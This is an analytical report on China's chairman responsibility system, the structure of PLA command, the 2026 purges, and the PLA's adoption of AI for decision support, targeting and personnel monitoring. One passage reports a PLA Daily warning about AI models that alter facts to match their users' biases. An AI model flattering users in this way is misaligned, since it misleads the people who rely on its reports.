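# China's Central Military Commission chairman responsibility system and the command of AI-enabled forces

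## The commission, its chairman and the army they command

The Chinese Communist Party commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), through the Central Military Commission. The commission's chairman, Xi Jinping since 2012, decides all major military matters under a rule the party calls the chairman responsibility system. The PLA has around two million troops and is adding artificial intelligence (AI) to how it finds targets, plans operations, passes orders and monitors its own personnel. This raises the question of whether an army that relies on AI and is commanded by one office is harder to seize, or easier because someone would need to take control of less.

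Centralized command could make a coup harder or easier. If every order starts with one person and travels over one network, few generals can move troops on their own authority, and software may detect those who try. But a plotter who once had to win over dozens of generals might now need only a headquarters, the network and the technicians who run it. Neither the chairman responsibility system nor the software may matter much, because officers in a crisis may obey the person whose authority they accept, regardless of the formal chain of command.

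### The party's army

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not to the Chinese state. The principle that "the Party commands the gun" goes back to a meeting at Gutian in 1929, two decades before the People's Republic was founded. According to *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, a study by Wirth (2025) for the German research institute SWP, the army's primary task is still to secure the party's rule, ahead of fighting foreign wars. Xi has often cited the fall of the Soviet Communist Party as a warning, and he blames it partly on a disloyal Red Army.

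China's army is already an instrument of the party, so the worry about which part of the party it will obey is more pressing than the fear of soldiers taking power from civilians, which is what a coup means in many countries. Wirth writes that the party leadership expects officers to protect the chairman against rivals inside the party and also to keep out of the party's internal struggles. It is hard to do both, because an officer who stays neutral in a struggle is not protecting the chairman.

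There are two Central Military Commissions, one belonging to the party and one to the state, and Xi chairs both. The party's Central Committee chooses the members of the party commission, and the national legislature chooses those of the state commission. The members are the same people, except during periods when one commission's membership has changed and the other's has not yet been updated. The state commission does little on its own, but it is legally distinct, and removing someone from it takes a separate act. When the legislature's standing committee dismissed two generals on August 28, 2026, the notice, published by CCTV News as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会决定免职的名单* (2026), listed their posts as seats on the Central Military Commission "of the People's Republic of China".

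Xi is also the only person who sits on both the commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership group. Wirth adds that no other member of that group attended even the key meetings on the army's future. As a side effect, the concentration of authority has left the party's other senior leaders further from the army than they otherwise might be, with Xi as the main link between the two.

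### Who sits on the commission now

The commission nominally has seven members. In October 2022 the party appointed six officers to serve beside Xi, but only one of them, Zhang Shengmin, remains. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported two active members, including Xi, after the August dismissals.

The Central Committee had an obvious chance to fill the commission's empty seats at its fifth plenum, held from October 26 to 29, 2026, but did not. The communiqué, Xinhua's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), records Zhang's election to the Politburo, the body of senior leaders one level below the Politburo Standing Committee, but no new commission member. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), also described Zhang as the only member besides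 Xi. On November 6 the legislature's standing committee approved more appointments, but all the posts listed in Xinhua's *受权发布丨全国人民代表大会常务委员会任命名单* (2026) are vice-chairmanships of the legislature's own committees. Five seats therefore still appear to be empty. The party usually names a new commission at its congress, which it will next hold in the second half of 2027, though an earlier plenum could appoint members sooner.

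Since 2017, seats on the commission have gone with particular jobs: two vice chairmen, the defense minister, the directors of the Joint Staff Department and the Political Work Department, and the secretary of the commission's discipline inspection body. An empty seat does not necessarily mean the job is vacant, because someone can do the job without having the seat. Xinhua's *Xi presents orders to promote two military officers to rank of general* (2026) recorded that Zhang Shuguang was already running the discipline body when Xi promoted him to full general in July 2026, but he has no seat on the commission. Observers cited in CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) thought acting or unconfirmed officers were filling many other senior roles.

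Somebody is presumably running the departments, but fewer people now have the standing to advise the chairman to his face or to contradict him. Yang (2026), in *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*, counts neither Xi nor Zhang Shengmin as a professionally trained military officer and argues that the two of them cannot manage a force of this size alone. Yang was writing in February, when it was unclear even how the Joint Staff Department was reporting to Xi.

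### What the 2016 reform removed

The present structure dates from a reorganization that the commission announced around the turn of 2016. Until then, four general departments stood between the commission and the troops: the General Staff, General Political, General Logistics and General Armaments Departments. Wirth describes them as self-contained fiefdoms, each headed by a commission member, that had long undermined the authority of the party leaders they were supposed to serve. Seven military regions controlled the troops, and the ground forces dominated both the regions and the departments. The PLA had no permanent headquarters for planning and directing operations and would have set one up when a war began.

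The reform abolished all four departments and moved their work into more than a dozen smaller bodies directly under the commission. Three of them matter most for the question of control:

- The Joint Staff Department plans operations, oversees command and control, and carries out the commission's operational orders.
- The Political Work Department handles personnel and political education, and reaches down through the political officers in every unit.
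- The General Office runs the commission's internal business. Wirth calls it the chairman's "eyes and ears", since it checks whether others are following his directives, and he has the heads of the discipline, legal and audit bodies reporting to it.

Five theater commands replaced the seven regions. Each is a joint headquarters that directs army, navy and air force units within its area. The services continued to recruit, train and equip forces but lost most of their say over how to use them. The service chiefs also lost their seats on the commission in 2017, when it shrank from eleven members to seven.

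The reform was only partly a gain for the chairman. It removed the power bases of senior officers who could block him, but it also created the PLA's first standing headquarters able to direct the entire army in peacetime. Before the reform, anyone who wanted to misuse the PLA as a whole would first have had to assemble the means of commanding it.

### From the chairman to a battalion

An operational order begins with Xi, who besides being chairman holds the title of commander-in-chief of the Joint Operations Command Center, the commission's headquarters for directing operations. From there it goes to the joint operations center of a theater command. The Eastern Theater Command, for example, covers Taiwan and the disputes with Japan in the East China Sea, while the Central Theater Command defends Beijing and serves as a strategic reserve. (For anyone worried about a seizure of power, the second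 of these is the one to watch.)

The theater's joint center then passes the order to the army, navy or air force headquarters inside the theater, which direct the formations below them. On land, the order goes to a group army, then a brigade of 5,000 to 6,000 soldiers, then a battalion of 700 to 800. The reform also reduced the layers of command here by replacing most divisions and regiments with brigades that can operate largely on their own.

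The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, is an exception because it stays under the commission's direct command. The theaters have operational control over its conventionally armed units, but the commission commands its nuclear units without going through a theater commander. One of the force's nine bases looks after the stored nuclear warheads.

Since April 2024, the Information Support Force, a separate arm directly under the commission, has managed the command and control systems that carry the PLA's orders. These include a nationwide fiber-optic network and a shared command platform that runs from the Joint Operations Command Center down to the tactical level. The force's officers run these systems but do not decide where units go.

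PLA doctrine calls for mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and leaves the method to subordinates. Wirth finds that the concentration of authority in Xi's hands instead encourages officers at each level to pass responsibility upward.

### Party committees and dual command

The party's own organization provides a second line of control alongside the military one. Lim (2026) describes it in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*. Units from the regimental level up have a party committee, whose standing committee of about five or six people decides all major issues, from operations to personnel and supplies. The political commissar, an officer responsible for party discipline and political education, typically serves as secretary, with the military commander as deputy secretary. Outside the committee the two are equals, an arrangement known as dual command.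 After they settle important questions with the committee, the commander carries out the military decisions and the commissar carries out the political ones. Battalions and companies also have political officers. In an emergency the commander may decide alone and report to the committee afterwards. A commissar can take over if the commander is out of action, as happened aboard the frigate *Yingtan* during a clash with Vietnamese forces in 1988.

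This is a real obstacle for a plotter, because a commander who wants to send a brigade where it should not go must persuade or get rid of an equal who is there on the party's behalf. It is harder to say how large the obstacle is. Lim concedes that the meaning of "emergency" can be too vague, and mentions scholars who think that commissars have always been the junior partner in practice. Commissars were once civilian overseers, but they now rise through the PLA's own ranks and, in Wirth's account, see themselves as military men. The principle of two equals also does not apply at the top. The commission counts as the highest party committee in the army, but its chairman has no equal on it.

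### Intelligentized forces

Chinese military writing distinguishes three stages of modernization. A mechanized force relies on the engines, armor and firepower of its platforms, meaning tanks, ships and aircraft. An informatized force links those platforms by computer, so that commanders share one picture of the battle, decide faster and strike more accurately from farther away. An intelligentized force relies on AI for sensing, planning and command, and in the weapons themselves. Wirth describes mechanized warfare as a confrontation between platforms, informatized warfare as one between whole systems, and intelligentized warfare as one between algorithms.

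Suppose a foreign warship approaches the coast. In a mechanized force, a radar operator spots it and reports by radio, and a nearby ship goes to meet it. In an informatized force, the warship appears on screens at several headquarters, and a staff officer chooses among missiles, aircraft and ships that can all detect it. In an intelligentized force, software combines the sensor reports, identifies the ship and ranks the possible responses. The software is a decision-support system if a person then chooses the response; otherwise, the weapon or the network is acting on its own.

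The PLA is a mixture of all three. It aimed to fully mechanize its ground forces by 2020, and Xi has repeatedly called for all three kinds of development at once. China's 2019 defense white paper described intelligentized warfare as on the horizon, and in 2025 Wirth judged that the term had still not become an official programmatic formula. The PLA therefore has many officers who pass orders to one another in the old way, with a growing amount of software in between.

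### What counts as capture

Capture here means that a group within the elite gains control of the army's orders. The group may act against the chairman, as when generals and Politburo members send troops to arrest him. It may act without him, as when he is dead or unconscious and people at headquarters start issuing their own orders. Or it may act in his name, as when his staff or technicians use his authority to send orders he never gave. This last kind is the hardest to notice, because officers further down might obey in good faith.

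Popular revolts and foreign cyberattacks resemble capture but work differently. A popular revolt comes from outside the elite, and the army either suppresses the crowd or refuses to. Revolt can lead to capture if leaders split over how to respond, but either can happen without the other. A foreign cyberattack may jam the network or plant false reports in it, usually to weaken the PLA rather than to govern China with it. The same break-in would be attempted capture if an insider did it to take control of the army for himself.

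An ordinary purge is the easiest event to confuse with capture, because outside observers see generals disappear in both cases. When the chairman removes officers using powers he already holds, he still heads the chain of command. It would be capture if someone else were choosing which officers to remove and using his signature to do it.

The boundary is not always clear. Under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, two vice chairmen of the commission, Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, ran the PLA largely unchecked, and when Hu ordered investigations into misconduct, Xu refused to open them. Wirth recounts this as a particularly serious transgression. It falls short of capture, because nobody turned the troops against Hu or gave orders under his name. But Hu chaired the commission for eight years without much of the control the post was supposed to give him, and Xi saw the state of the army he inherited as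 a threat to his own authority and to the party's rule.

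## What the chairman responsibility system requires

Since 1982, a short clause in China's state constitution has put the Central Military Commission under a chairman responsibility system. The clause does not list the decisions that belong to the chairman or require anyone to tell him when somebody else makes them. Hu Jintao had formal authority under this clause, but his vice chairmen kept it from him in practice. Most of what Xi has added since 2012 is procedure.

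The English name is slightly misleading. The political scientist Holly Snape explains in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* that the Chinese word for the chairman's "responsibility" (*fuze*) means being in charge. A different word (*zeren*) covers the responsibility of the people below him, who must answer for carrying the system out. But a chairman who decides everything has no collective leadership to share the blame, as James Mulvenon points out in *The Yuan Stops Here*, a 2015 article on how the term "chairman responsibility system" came into use.

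Under the official definition, the chairman is responsible for all of the commission's work, leads and commands the country's armed forces, and decides all major questions of defense and military development. Officers of the Political Work Department set out this definition in a 2020 question-and-answer session, which the Washington think tank CSIS has translated.

### The texts, from 1982 to 2026

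| Date | Text or step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | State constitution | Put the state commission under the chairman responsibility system |
| November 2012 | Revised work rules of the commission | Brought the system into the commission's own procedures |
| 2014 | Opinions on putting the system into practice | Introduced three mechanisms for enforcing it |
| October 2017 | Amended party charter | Gave the chairman overall responsibility for the party commission's work |
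| November 2017 | Commission opinion on deepening the system | Set requirements for every level of the armed forces |
| 2018 | New regulations and a special inspection tour | Checked whether units were complying |
| 2020 | Regulations on party building in the military | Defined the system and assigned duties to each level |
| January 2026 | Revised disciplinary rules, issued in December 2025 | Made failure to implement the system an explicit violation |

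Xi began with the work rules, which the commission revised at the first executive meeting after he became chairman. The public campaign came two years later. Mulvenon found that military newspapers began using the term "chairman responsibility system" in late October 2014, shortly before Xi held a conference on political work at Gutian, and had printed it in more than 100 articles by mid-2015.

Until 2017, the chairman responsibility system appeared in the state constitution but not in the party charter, so strictly speaking it covered only the state commission. Snape treats the amendment that added it to the charter as closing a loophole, because the party and state commissions can briefly have different chairmen after a party congress.

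The commission's opinion followed within two weeks. Mulvenon (2022) quotes long passages from it in *CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress*, his testimony to a US congressional commission. Many of them exhort the forces, for example to be absolutely loyal, pure and reliable so that Xi can "feel assured". In a circular from the same days, the commission asked the army to "never worry him". In 2018 the commission turned to enforcement and sent six teams on an inspection tour devoted entirely to the chairman responsibility system. The 2020 regulations then placed the system in a code of 79 articles that took more than a year to draft. The Politburo passed it that June.

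The Star's *Chinese military issues new rules to ‘prioritise strict political discipline’* (2025) reports that failure to implement the system is now a punishable violation in its own right, alongside "erroneous political remarks" and failure to comply with the commission's orders. The separate listing suggests that an officer can commit this violation without disobeying anyone, perhaps by deciding a matter he should have referred to his superiors. Caixin's *China’s Military Issues New Rules to Tighten Oversight of Senior Officers* (2026) reports that the commission added measures on the education, management and supervision of senior officers in May 2026.

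Outsiders can read little in full beyond the constitution and the party charter. The commission's work rules matter most for daily practice, and Snape knows them only through a 2018 article by Ou Jianping in the journal *China Leadership Science*. She relies on others' reports of the 2014 document, and for the 2020 regulations she cites the question-and-answer session. The PLA Daily, the commission's newspaper, did not give full details of the latest disciplinary rules. Outsiders therefore learn about the system largely from people with an interest in presenting it as orderly and complete.

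### What needs the chairman's approval or signature

By Ou's account, as Snape cites it, the work rules require the chairman's approval for:

- troop operations and command
- the appointment and removal of senior officers, and any rewards and punishments that fall to the commission
- significant changes to organization and staffing
- the military budget and final accounts, spending on major projects, and the disposal of major assets
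- the research, development and import of major weapons
- major military activities and important exchanges with foreign militaries
- executive and expanded meetings of the commission, along with their agendas
- trips by vice chairmen and other members outside Beijing to inspect troops

The chairman must also review and sign every official document issued in the commission's name. He chairs the commission's meetings or delegates this to a vice chairman. The rules reportedly describe the vice chairmen's role as assisting the chairman.

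The chairman's control over meetings and travel restricts the generals closest to him. They cannot convene the commission by themselves or put a subject on its agenda. A vice chairman who wanted to build a following among the group armies would have to ask Xi's permission for each visit.

Xi also runs the party and the state, so he cannot study everything on this list. Phillip Saunders, in a March 2026 essay, *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, says that the system is constrained because high-level attention is the scarcest resource in government. Xi presumably approves a good deal based on what his staff have prepared. The passages that Snape quotes also give no thresholds for when the chairman's approval is required. A group army surely needs it to leave its region, and a company surely does not need it for a training march, but it is unclear where between these cases the requirement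 begins.

### The three mechanisms

The list of approvals specifies who decides, but it does not ensure that questions reach the chairman or that anyone carries out his decisions. The 2014 document introduced three mechanisms to do so: request-and-report rules, supervision and inspection, and information services.

The party uses request-and-report rules throughout its own organization and the state. A lower party organization that faces a listed matter must ask a designated higher one for instructions before it acts, then carry them out and report back on what it did. Xi has revived the practice to learn about local problems and to press lower bodies to follow central policy. Snape notes that too many requests can create backlogs. This seems likely in the PLA, where officers already tend to pass responsibility upward and anyone who fears punishment for not asking has good reason to ask about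 everything.

The chairman responsibility system requires supervision and inspection because the unit that carries out an order also writes the report on it. Higher authorities review progress, order corrections and check that they are made. If an instruction from the chairman stalls, Mulvenon writes, inspectors are supposed to identify who is resisting it.

*Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?*, a 2024 University of Tokyo working paper by Jaehwan Lim, quotes Xi's complaint that party committees had found almost none of the corrupt officers at their own level and had sometimes covered for them. Most cases came to light through higher-level inspection teams or complaints from the ranks. The commission therefore took discipline inspection away from the party committees and put it under its own discipline body. This also let Xi get information without relying on the commanders and commissars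 whose performance he wanted to judge.

**Information services.** The chairman needs material on which to base a decision. This mechanism is meant to widen the channels through which reports reach him, regulate them better, and have staff verify the contents and pick out what is useful. Much of the work appears to belong to the commission's General Office, which according to Lim manages the flow of information through the commission's bureaucracy. Xi installed a longtime civilian aide there, Zhong Shaojun, who became its director in 2018. (Whether honest information gets through is a separate problem.)

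Official texts describe the aim as a "closed loop". Suppose the Eastern Theater Command wants to move a brigade to the coast for six weeks of joint exercises. Published accounts support the outline below, though the exact route through the offices in Beijing is a reconstruction.

1. The theater's party committee discusses the proposal and decides to ask for approval. It cannot settle the matter itself if the movement counts as a troop operation or a major military activity.
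2. The request goes up to the commission. The Joint Staff Department examines the plan, and the General Office gathers whatever else Xi should know, such as the brigade's readiness or the likely reaction in Taiwan.
3. Xi approves the request directly or allows it onto the agenda of a commission meeting. The members can give their opinions, but he decides.
4. If the order takes the form of a commission document, Xi signs it. The order then goes down the operational chain of command to the brigade.
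5. The brigade's place in the party hierarchy may also change. The 2020 regulations specify which party organization leads a unit while it takes part in joint training or a combat mission, so the brigade's commissar should know whose instructions count during the exercise.
6. The brigade reports its departure, its arrival and any problems. The theater's party committee reports to the commission that it has carried out the decision.
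7. Inspectors can compare these reports with what they find at the site. If the brigade arrived a week late, they try to establish who held it up, and they can order a correction or refer the case for discipline.

If a theater commander moved the brigade on his own, the commission would have no request on file and no approval from Xi, and the brigade's commissar might ask to see that approval. The procedure protects much less against someone who can produce a convincing approval in the chairman's name, because subordinate officers who obeyed it would be following the rules.

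### The "vice-chairman responsibility system"

Publicity about the chairman responsibility system in 2014 and 2015 mocked the way the commission had worked under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao as a "vice-chairman responsibility system". Mulvenon reads the phrase as implying that both men were figureheads and that the professional officers serving as vice chairmen ran the PLA.

In the brigade example, the vice chairmen would have settled the matter and the chairman might have heard about it afterwards. Snape reports two explanations for why they had so much freedom. Chairmen may have delegated the work to them. Under Hu, the vice chairmen owed their promotions to Jiang and may have remained loyal to him.

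Lim puts more weight on the structure of the commission. The chairman is normally its only civilian and usually has little military experience, so he depends on a few senior officers for information. Lim accepts that the chairman responsibility system partly compensates for this by giving him the final say. But the final say is less useful if he knows only what his generals choose to tell him, and Lim thinks its value depends heavily on the chairman's own expertise and preferences.

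The party made Hu's vice chairmen, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, its standard example of how the system can fail. After Xi had them investigated, official writers accused them of hollowing out and weakening (*xuhua ruohua*) the chairman responsibility system and of monopolizing power. Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman, repeated the accusation in 2019 to argue that the system needed "complete, scientific, effective mechanisms" to enforce it.

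Most of the conduct in the party's charge against Guo and Xu took place before the work rules mentioned the system and before the three mechanisms existed. Snape observes that people may have regarded the two men's authority as legitimate at the time, and that the party can apply its rules retroactively. So even if the current chairman tolerates a practice, an officer cannot be sure it is safe.

The official history of the system is also flexible. A 2017 article in *Xuexi Shibao*, the Central Party School's newspaper, called it a "secret weapon" that had defeated Zhang Guotao, who split from the party leadership in the 1930s, and Lin Biao, whom the party accuses of plotting a coup in 1971. Both episodes predate the 1982 clause. Mulvenon, who quotes the article, categorizes the claim under "cautionary tales". If the term can cover any occasion on which a leader kept control of the army, almost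 any challenge to him can count as a violation of the system.

### The charge against Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli

On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. *‘Zero tolerance’ in anti-graft war* (Jiang, 2026), an account in the state-run China Daily, reports that the PLA Daily published an editorial on the case that evening. The editorial's Chinese text, reproduced in *Breaking News Bombshell! Official Confirmation* (Erickson, 2026), accuses the two men of having "seriously trampled on and damaged" the chairman responsibility system. It also accuses them of betraying the leadership's trust, encouraging political and corruption problems that threatened the party's control of the army, harming the commission's prestige, and damaging the PLA's ability to fight.

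The wording shows how the leadership wanted officers to understand the case. A case about corruption alone would not have required any mention of the chairman's authority. The phrase grouped Zhang and Liu with Guo and Xu, but used a more violent verb. Most analysts took it to mean that Zhang and Liu had undermined Xi.

The editorial does not identify any order they ignored, meeting they held or unit they moved. "Trampling" could refer to making decisions without approval, being slow to carry out instructions, handing out promotions or arguing with Xi about policy. Snape notes that the duty to comply is so broad that questioning the military reforms can count as disloyalty. The charge is therefore poor evidence for rumors of a coup, and equally poor evidence that the dispute was harmless.

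Tang (2026), in *More Information Links Zhang Youxia’s Purge to 2027 Preparations*, concludes that Zhang and Xi disagreed over the pace of preparation for the PLA's 2027 goals. Xi set these goals for the PLA's hundredth anniversary, and they include better joint operations between the services. Tang compared the PLA Daily's articles on Zhang and Liu with its earlier coverage of He Weidong, another vice chairman who was removed. An article of January 31 tied the investigation of Zhang and Liu directly to the 2027 goal, and one of February 2 described their removal as clearing "roadblocks" to the PLA's development. The articles about He had mentioned the goal without connecting it to his removal. Tang also cites slow progress in joint training as evidence of the disagreement.

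The comparison makes a policy dispute more plausible, since the newspaper speaks for the commission and chooses its set phrases carefully. But the dispute is still an inference from propaganda language, and nobody has published an instruction from Xi on training that Zhang refused to carry out.

The formal findings eight months later made the January charge harder to interpret. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported on September 21 that investigators had found cliques, disloyalty and dishonesty toward the party, and huge bribes for help with promotions. Xinhua's longer Chinese version adds that the two men had failed to control their relatives and staff. The Politburo approved their expulsion from the party, and the case went to military prosecutors. Neither version mentions the chairman responsibility system, even though the disciplinary rules now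 contain an offense that seems to fit.

The leadership may have dropped the accusation, or it may have preferred not to publicize that its most senior general had defied the chairman. The summary may also follow the usual format for corruption cases. The two sets of charges are compatible. The chairman is supposed to decide who becomes a general, so officers who sold their help with senior promotions would have interfered with one of his reserved powers.

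### Working machinery or rhetoric

Scholars disagree about how much difference the system has made. Snape argues that its existence has changed how the chairman makes and enforces decisions, though she does not claim that it works as intended. She points to dozens of documents issued or revised over 13 years, and thinks it unlikely that Xi would have spent so long building something he regarded as a slogan. In her account, the rules work together with the abolition of the general departments, which could once block an order. The Joint Operations Command Center was first under the Joint Staff Department, but by 2022 it appears to have answered only to the commission, which gives Xi a more direct route to the theaters.

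Lim calls the renewed emphasis on the system "largely a rhetorical move" that brings no meaningful institutional change to relations between the party and the army. He writes that leaders have stressed the system before when they felt their authority was being challenged. The party committees and political commissars work much as they did. Apart from the chairman, no civilian in the Politburo may handle military affairs, and no party body outside the PLA may interfere in its appointments or discipline. The reforms even reduced civilian involvement, as local party secretaries stopped serving as first commissars of reserve units after 2016.

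Lim and Snape disagree partly because they measure different things. Lim asks whether the Communist Party as an institution has gained control over the army, and finds that it has not. Snape mainly examines how the chairman's decisions are transmitted. A system that gives one man more control but excludes the rest of the party would fit both accounts, and Lim describes the outcome as the personalization of control. This matters for the question of capture because such a system gives nobody outside the PLA a regular role in checking whether the chairman's orders are really his.

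They do differ over whether the procedures add anything to the chairman's power. The early publicity supports Lim's view. Mulvenon noticed in 2015 that the term appeared only in discussions of political work and party control, not in writing about wartime command, doctrine or promotions. But the work rules that Ou described three years later cover operations and senior appointments. Either the system had expanded in the meantime or the newspapers had never reported its operational side.

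There is little evidence about how the system works day to day. In *The Cult of Xi*, written after the 2017 congress, Mulvenon cites an observer with apparently good sources who said that Xi went to the commission's building at least twice a week and proposed some of the reform plans himself, leaving the other members to approve them. Mulvenon still wondered whether analysts were "too influenced by the press releases" and whether constant demands for obedience might be a sign of doubt.

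Saunders takes a position between the two. He thinks that Xi claimed the right to decide everything but for years left much of the PLA's customary autonomy intact. Each part of the force received its proportional share of promotions, and generals waited their turn to advance by age group. The purges of 2013 to 2015 mostly spared operational commanders, although corruption was widespread among them. Xi needed allies inside the PLA and had to choose them from a small pool of officers with the right age and experience. On this view, the rule gave Xi real power, but he left much of it unused until the latest purges, which showed that he was willing to use it against anyone.

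The purges are the best evidence available. They show that Xi's power over senior appointments is real, since he emptied most of the commission's seats, apparently without open resistance. The monitoring looks much weaker. Saunders notes that Xi tried tighter supervision in the 2016 reforms and that it failed, probably because the supervisors themselves became corrupt. The likely cases he names include Zhong Shaojun, the aide in the General Office, and Miao Hua, who kept the files on officers' political reliability as head of the Political Work Department. If Zhang Youxia did trample on the system, he did so despite years of inspections meant to prevent it.

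The system also requires little of the commission as a body. Snape argues that the rules had already weakened the commission relative to its chairman, and that the reforms had moved much of the warfighting expertise to the theater commands. This is a reply to analysts who worry about the empty seats and assume that the missing generals were a check on Xi or a source of expertise. A later essay, *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026), also concludes that Xi appears willing to tolerate a hollowed-out commission. Under the work rules as Ou describes them, a chairman with a single vice chairman can still approve operations, sign orders and appoint generals.

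## Where AI enters the PLA's command, targeting and monitoring

Xi has few generals left to advise him, and for several years the PLA has been asking companies and laboratories for software that could do part of a general staff's work. AI has four roles in the chain of command. It helps commanders understand a situation and choose a plan, finds targets and matches them with weapons, steers unmanned vehicles, and monitors people, possibly including the PLA's own officers and soldiers.

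Outsiders know much more about what the PLA wants than about what its units use. A researcher may propose a system in a journal, a purchasing office may ask for bids on it, and a brigade may test a prototype in an exercise, all without the system ever reaching ordinary troops. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI, because reliable, systematic information is not available.

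| Use | Place in the chain | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Headquarters at any level, down to the battalion | Prototypes in simulations, and one report of a battalion-level system in service |
| Target finding and assignment | Between the sensors and the units that fire | Many requests and prototypes, and one commercial system in an exercise |
| Unmanned weapons | Front-line units | Real vehicles on parade and in exercises, with an unknown degree of autonomy |
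| Monitoring of personnel | Bases, networks, phones and training centers | Requests that may or may not concern soldiers, and one brigade that scores training |

### The procurement evidence

Much of what outsiders know comes from researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Foreign Affairs article *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) reports findings from thousands of procurement requests the PLA published over three years. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by the same researchers, explains their method and covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024.

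The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick out AI-related notices from a larger collection of PLA procurement notices. The model also translated the notices and extracted project details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and consulted the original Chinese for the requests they analyzed. They defined "AI-related" broadly, so the 9,000 notices cover data management systems and virtual-reality platforms as well as target-recognition software.

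The researchers found the PLA experimenting with AI on land, at sea, in the air, in space and on computer networks. Most of the requests they reviewed had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out cheap prototypes and expected some to fail. In the Foreign Affairs article, the researchers argue that the leadership is also motivated by distrust of the PLA's chain of command, which it fears could not keep up with an enemy in a fast-changing war. Decision-support systems might then make up for officers who have hardly any combat experience. A request for software would not normally state this motive, so this part of the argument depends on other evidence about how the leadership sees its officers.

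Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that the requests also cannot show whether anyone delivered a working product. They did not count requests by purpose, because many were vague or covered several tasks. They also left out references to individual notices, which are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check the examples.

Contract awards are closer to actual purchases. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studied 2,857 award notices from the same two years. But a firm can win a contract without being able to do the work. In February 2026 the PLA banned Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a supplier with 266 employees, from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding materials. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (The Diplomat, 2026) calls this kind of violation common.

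### Decision support for commanders

A decision-support system leaves the choice to an officer, but it sorts the reports, maps and sensor data beforehand, and so largely determines which facts he sees first and which options look reasonable.

Some of the software requests that Probasco and colleagues describe would serve headquarters near the top of the chain of command. The PLA wanted software to follow world events through news, social media and business data, and to predict political tensions, natural disasters and social unrest. At least one request was for help for operational-level commanders planning responses to "major international and domestic events". Domestic events matter here because the PLA's first task is to protect the party's rule, and a system that warns of unrest in Taipei could presumably also warn of unrest in Chengdu.

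Other systems would work at lower levels of command. *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham 2025), published in Defense One, surveys several of them. One is "Aiwu LLM+", a planning assistant from a laboratory at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. It combines a large language model with data analysis and a chat-style interface, and is meant to run inside existing command software.

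One system may already be in service. In April 2026, CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* reported that the PLA had deployed an AI agent for decision support at battalion level, based on a paper in the journal Command Control and Simulation by researchers with ties to the PLA and its National University of Defense Technology. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* describes what appears to be the same tool. In simulated amphibious assaults, the tool made decisions 43 percent faster than experienced commanders and was more than 90 percent accurate at identifying relevant information.

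Neither figure measures whether the decisions were good. A tool could pick out the relevant reports nearly every time, recommend landing on the wrong beach and still get both scores. The results also come from simulations, in which the designers decide what the enemy does. Until someone describes how an ordinary battalion uses the system, it is safer to call it a prototype.

*Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* (Chen, 2024) describes the most ambitious experiment, a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of the PLA's National Defense University. A team under the engineer Jia Chenxing modeled it on human commanders, including their experience, habits of thought, personality and flaws. The software holds supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. No AI system may do so in the real army, and the team confines this one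 to the laboratory.

War games have prestige in the PLA, partly because it has not fought a major war since 1979. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes AI wargaming and planning tools as a substitute for the combat experience the PLA lacks. According to notes accompanying *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, Xi personally signed the order awarding a military merit citation to Hu Xiaofeng, the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargame. Hu works at the same Joint Operations College, which is part of a university that reports directly to the commission.

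According to Nouwens, simulations train officers who have never fought and produce data for an eventual "command brain" that would help run a real war. A model trained on that data would also learn the simulations' errors. PLA researchers think AI-enabled command is still far off, and they name political risk, bias, unreliable systems and a shortage of trustworthy data and skilled people as obstacles. In July 2026 a PLA Daily essay, *推动智能化指挥控制能力跃升* (2026), was still calling for a leap in intelligentized command and control, which suggests that the PLA had not yet made it.

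PLA Daily has also published an article describing AI models that alter facts to match their users' biases as a "severe threat" (Liu 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). Commanders whose subordinates tell them what they want to hear might hope that software would correct for this, but its output could be just as biased towards their views.

### Finding targets and assigning weapons

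US doctrine divides targeting into six steps: find a target, fix its position and identity, track it, choose a weapon and a moment, attack, and assess the damage. Most of the targeting requests in the Georgetown study concern the first three steps, and a few concern damage assessment. The PLA asked for software to recognize camouflaged soldiers, to pick out submarines in sonar recordings, and to combine satellite images, radar and video to keep track of a moving ship between satellite passes.

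This software processes sensor data before it reaches the headquarters that gives the order to fire. If a foreign warship approached the coast, the software would reduce thousands of radar returns and images to one marked object with a name, a course and a level of confidence. It would not decide whether to attack, but a staff officer with only two minutes would have little chance to question the identification.

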